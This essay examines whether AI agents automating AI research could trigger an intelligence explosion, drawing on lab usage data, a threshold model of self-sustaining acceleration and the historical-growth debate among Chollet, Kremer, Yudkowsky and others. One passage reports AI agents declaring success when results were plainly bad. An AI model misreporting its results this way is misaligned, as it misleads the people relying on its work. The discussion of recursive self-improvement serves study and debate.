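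OpenAI's researchers are rapidly increasing their use of agents. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at the prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers now use up to $23,000 worth a day. But spending is an input to research, and a company could double its spending on agents while getting only 10% more research done.

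OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures where agents still do badly. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs trained models.

Under Amdahl's law, such uneven ability limits the overall speedup. If a project needs one task that agents do in minutes and another that they usually get wrong, its pace depends mostly on the second task.

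### Where people are still the slow step

At both companies, people choose what to work on. Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude-based agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power.

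But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, as they usually do for AlphaEvolve, and deciding what to score may be the hardest part of such work. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could make better decisions than researchers during a project. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step proposed by the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the step proposed by Mythos Preview in April 2026 in 64%.

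These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In a second set of 127, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be most useful as a second opinion, though it would still need some way to tell a good human decision from a bad one.

Agents have more trouble when they have to run a whole project without a clear score. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra describe four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the work. The agents designed weak experiments, drifted from their original plans when these proved difficult, lost track of earlier decisions, and declared success when the results were plainly bad. Four attempts is a very small sample, and today's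 models may do much better, since the study appeared in January.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. The company found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Catching the rest would still have required a person or a better test.

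The staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. When they can try only a few ideas, choosing the wrong one wastes weeks. Choosing well matters less if agents can try a hundred, but someone then has to make sense of all the results.

Anthropic argues that human judgement may not hold back progress for long. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI agents are good at this kind of work. Models may also acquire judgement in time, just as they learned to explain jokes.

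The first part of the argument is plausible, but it only shows that progress can be fast while people still choose the direction. Choosing and checking would take up a growing share of the time, as a manager's approvals do when the work gets faster. The second part is a forecast, and the test of next steps gives it some support.

OpenAI deliberately leaves some decisions to people. It says its staff still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. Better models could make some of this work unnecessary, but a company may still want a person to decide, just as a law might impose a waiting period to slow self-improvement.

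### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine many of these limits into one condition. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs if the product of three factors is greater than 1.

| Factor | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster | About 1 |
| Response of research effort to capability | How much more research gets done for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Unknown; roughly 9% a point |
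| Response of capability to algorithms | How many points a gain in algorithmic efficiency adds | 0.065 points for each 1% |

To see why the threshold is about 15%, suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15.4% more productive, research effort rises by 1% (0.065 × 15.4). With a return of 1, this is just enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find, so progress continues at the same pace. Above the threshold, progress speeds up. At 9% a point, research effort rises by only about 0.6%, which is too little to maintain the pace.

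The 9% comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at the time of 3.7 Sonnet and made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as in the staff survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

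Even if the staff did not exaggerate, 9% may be too high because labour is only one part of research effort. If labour and computing power are equally important and σ is 1, four times the labour doubles research effort, or about 4.4% a point.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the second factor, based on the value of better agents. Older studies imply that one more point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of an agent. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running agents gives the gain in total research effort. At 30%, the loop would reach the threshold once agents took up about half of all research spending, but at 15% it would fall just short even if they took up all of it. No company publishes that share, however, and the older studies used models that are long out of date.

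The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more computing power for training raise capability in the same way. If better algorithms raise capability only in larger training runs, the third factor shrinks when the supply of chips stops growing. The value of 1 for the return to research comes from a period of steady growth, so it may not hold during an acceleration.

The second factor has probably been rising. Slightly improving a model that can barely write code adds little to research, but a small improvement in a capable agent may let it finish a whole class of tasks alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them.

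The paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's assessment and the staff reports of a 12-fold gain. If the true gain had tripled from 4-fold to 12-fold, the latest improvements would have met the threshold as long as they took no more than seven index points, or three or four if labour counts as only half of research effort. These figures make the September estimate look out of date, but they can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the two reports come from different surveys and the company hasn't published its internal models' scores on this index.

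Crossing this threshold might bring only a temporary burst of growth, even if no algorithm is close to its maximum efficiency. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes less than twice as efficient, because the other process still uses the same amount of computing power. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the second process too.

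## Whether the human record predicts what AI will do

Civilisation has improved its own tools and methods for thousands of years without running away. Several critics of the intelligence explosion treat that history as a forecast for AI. Their argument goes:

1. Civilisation already improves its own ability to solve problems.
2. It has not exploded.
3. Whatever held it back applies to AI as well.
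4. So AI will not explode either.

The argument that large firms are already superhuman is a narrower version of this one. Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but people disagree about how moderate past growth has been and whether AI faces the same obstacles.

### Chollet's case for linear progress

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argues that AI will improve at about the pace civilisation has. He thinks people solve problems mostly with things outside their heads, such as books, mathematics, computers and institutions. Civilisation keeps improving these, so "the recursive loop has been in action for a long time", and better brains would only be one more improvement. He says the loop has so far produced roughly linear progress, and he expects the same with AI. MIRI published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage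 reply.

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that progress is linear because discoveries get exponentially harder, which cancels out the exponential growth in resources. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and then grew about tenfold in 50 years. Computers became a million times faster after 1960. Yet in his judgement physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

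He supports this with a small simulation. A new field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each spends 100 units of effort on whichever remaining discoveries bring the most impact. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet describes this as an exponential decline, but the numbers don't fit. In an exponential decline, each contribution would be the same fraction of the one before, but here the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. Under the model's assumptions, total impact at first grows with the square root of total effort, so four researchers achieve about twice as much as one. Until researchers have collected about two-thirds of the field's impact, exponentially growing effort therefore produces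 exponentially growing impact, at half the rate. His model doesn't give linear progress before that point, and may not give it afterward.

Chollet also models a self-improving AI and finds that its progress dies away. But he assumes that each discovery has less impact than the last by a fixed factor, which is equivalent to assuming that the return on reinvestment, k, is below 1. He admits that he gathered no data, and that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries are available.

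Chollet claimed that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant percentage. Yudkowsky's main reply is that world economic output has done roughly that for many decades. This is a weaker reply to the claim about science, because an economy can grow by adding people and machines. Yudkowsky agrees that recent scientific progress has been more or less linear, though he suspects that bureaucracy is to blame. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who shares some of Chollet's doubts, thinks science has sped up because scientific advances help produce further ones. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. None of the three offers a measure of scientific progress that could settle the matter.

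Even exponential growth wouldn't by itself amount to an explosion. A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, notes that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially, but nobody would call that a wealth explosion.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Over a much longer period, growth looks faster than exponential. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this with a loop:

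1. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use each one.
2. Better technology lets the same land support more people. For most of history, population grew until it had used up the gain, which left people about as poor as before.
3. The extra people invent more.

In Kremer's simplest model, this makes the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

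growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

Here p is population, g is how much each person adds to technology, and 1 − α is land's share of economic output. When population doubles, its percentage growth rate also doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model of computer speeds. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended such a curve in their 1960 model, in which population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They presumably chose the day as a joke. The world's actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

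The table shows Kremer's figures, with the time population would take to double at each rate.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | about 1 million | below 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 million | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 million | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
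| 1960–1970 | 3 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the Old World, which had the most land and so probably the most people initially, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, mainland Australia third and Tasmania fourth. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate, and there are too few cases to separate these causes.

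### How good are the data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked into where estimates of early world population came from. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off jump fits the data at least as well.

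Other long-run estimates are little help because they share sources with Kremer's. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used figures for the years before 1500 draw heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer's. Brad DeLong's estimates of world output use Kremer's population figures directly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth in DeLong's data rose in line with the size of the economy, but this finding rests partly on Kremer's data.

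Kremer's equation also fits recent centuries much better than the distant past. In his main estimate, every extra billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to yearly growth. At that rate, the population would have taken about 46,000 years to grow from 4 million to 170 million, but in his table it took 10,000.

Some people still defend the view that growth has accelerated steadily. A long comment on Garfinkel's post argues that a series of separate exponentials needs more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, and fits badly even after 1500, when the data are best. Another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that the growth rate doesn't have to rise in full proportion to the size of the economy. If the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size raised to the power B, growth is exponential when B is 0, and the economy reaches infinite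 size in finite time when B is anything above 0. Kremer's simple model has B at 1. The commenter estimates B at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, judges that the record fits accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously.

Growth was far faster in 1960 than in 1600, whether it accelerated smoothly or in one or two jumps. So the human record shows self-improvement speeding up, but very slowly, and then no longer speeding up. It therefore matters why the acceleration stopped.

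### How the loop broke, and whether AI could mend it

In the fuller version of his model, Kremer attributes the end of the acceleration to people having fewer children. The growth rate of technology rose with population until technology was improving faster than population could grow, and people became richer. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant they gave up more income to spend time raising them. New ideas no longer led to a proportional increase in the number of people who could come up with more. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

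If this account is right, AI could replace the link that broke in the loop. A reader commenting on *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* notes that AI systems can copy themselves, so human population growth might no longer be the main constraint. A company that earns money from AI workers can buy chips to run more of them. Parents tended to have fewer children as they got richer, but a richer company has no obvious reason to want fewer AI workers.

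The new loop would still differ from the old one, because each improvement might add less labour. Suppose land's share of output is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate. Doubling technology then lets the same land support eight times as many people at the same standard of living, because eight times as many workers produce four times as much and the better technology doubles that. But if an AI company has a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of its software gives it only twice as many AI researchers. That may be too few to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement, even if each round is quick.

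Historical data don't settle whether the extra labour would be enough. Kremer combines his long-run results with modern growth rates to get values that imply a return to research of about 2. In the research equation, that would be enough for AI software to accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply a return of about 0.3, which is far too low. Much of the gap arises because Kremer measures research effort by the whole population, which he takes to be growing by 1% a year, while Bloom and colleagues count only research, which grew by more than 4% a year.

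### Was the brain the constraint?

Even if people never managed an intelligence explosion, AI might, because it may have options that people lacked. Yudkowsky points out that people reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in better tools, but could never use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could make all three kinds of investment, so he expects its growth to be much faster than humanity's.

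Yudkowsky compares relying on the human record to a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas criticised in the 1970s. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers began to expect it, and the old pattern shifted. Similarly, Moore's law describes how quickly engineers with ordinary brains improved chips, and Yudkowsky asks why it should hold for minds that think a million times as fast. Such minds would experience the equivalent of the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours.

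Robin Hanson prefers the outside view, psychologists' term for predicting an event from similar past events instead of from its details. This usually works better for questions such as when someone will finish a project, but the past events Hanson uses are the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. He suggested that after another such transition, the economy could double in a week to a month. Someone else in the same debate compared the intelligence explosion to prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Both forecasts rely on history, but they disagree because they use different parts of it. Yudkowsky instead uses models that depend on quantities that are hard to observe, and he concedes that they give only vague predictions.

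Chollet's best answer to Yudkowsky uses the same fact about brains. If human abilities grew enormously over 10,000 years while brains stayed the same, the brain doesn't seem to have been what held people back. A gifted person 10,000 years ago couldn't read, probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, and had little knowledge to build on. Chollet says the environment is still the bottleneck, and that improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology.

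The answer shows that tools matter a lot, but something can stay the same for centuries and still be a constraint. A farmer with one field can keep raising the harvest with better seed, even though a second field would have helped all along. To find out whether brains are a constraint, we have to ask what would happen if they changed. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI research would go perhaps 50 times as fast. He thinks that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed it up fivefold at most.

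By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold speedup requires all but about 2% of the work to get faster, which looks optimistic. Anthropic's staff have reported getting through 4 to 12 times as much work with AI, while the company's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. If those estimates are roughly right, they count against both positions. Adding machine labour sped up AI research, so human thinking had been a constraint. But the pace of progress rose much less than staff output, as Chollet would expect if other bottlenecks take over.

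Another reason Chollet doubts that a better mind would help much is that he thinks every intelligence is specialised for its own environment. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most possible problems have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. Suppose one method always predicts that a coin has a 73% chance of landing heads, and another learns from previous tosses. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the learning method puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. This method will do well with almost any biased coin, so it is more general in a useful sense, even though neither method can beat chance on a fair coin.

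His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Human players grow up with strong opponents and centuries of recorded games, which is the kind of environment Chollet has in mind. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and became far better than any person after three days of playing against itself. An AI can therefore sometimes create the environment it learns from. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program always had a perfect evaluator, and most research has nothing comparable.

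### Why clever people don't make themselves cleverer

In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, the economist Bryan Caplan observes that individual adults with high IQs don't usually get smarter over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. He asks, "If they can't do it, who can?" Chollet adds that people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power over the world either. Barak agrees and cites William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who had little influence as an adult. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also doubts that programs will design better and better versions of themselves. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang closely examines the assumptions behind that idea in his 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter".

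Caplan's observation is correct, but it has an explanation that wouldn't apply to AI. Researchers who study intelligence can't use what they learn to rebuild their own brains. Their failure to improve themselves is weak evidence about a system that can edit its own code or train its successor.

Human intelligence also varies little compared with what might be possible. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI reply that it couldn't have had much new machinery. If a mental ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten. Selection can hardly favour an ability that rare, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species. People therefore differ mostly in how well they run the same basic design. Studying the cleverest chimpanzees wouldn't have revealed that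 a related species could reach the Moon.

Data on people with IQs between 70 and 160 can't show whether the returns to intelligence keep rising beyond that range or soon level off. The narrow range is therefore a reason for uncertainty, not evidence that much greater intelligence would bring much greater power.

Caplan also argues that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Kremer's loop did, but only after the population had grown about 2,000-fold from its level in 10,000 BC. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a supernova's heat is finite but still enough to kill anyone nearby. The important question is how far above human ability AI would level off, and we can't answer it from examples of other processes.

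### What each side would have to show

A sceptic who argues that AI won't have an intelligence explosion because people never had one has to identify a particular limit that held people back, and give evidence that it also binds a system able to change its own design. Good evidence would come from a company where AI does nearly all the research while the supply of chips stays fixed. If progress there slowed even as the AI researchers got better, the obstacle would be the problems or the experiments rather than human brains.

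Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has to show that redesigning minds produces larger gains than improving tools did. Each version of an AI would have to be better than the last at finding further improvements, by enough to make up for the easy ones already having been found. Showing that an AI can edit itself, or that the edited version is better at programming, isn't enough. Weco's ignition test measured the gain in finding improvements for a single step, and the improved agent's final results were no better than the human-made agent's. A stronger test would use many more runs and several generations of agents, and would let the agents change their models' weights as well as their scaffolds.
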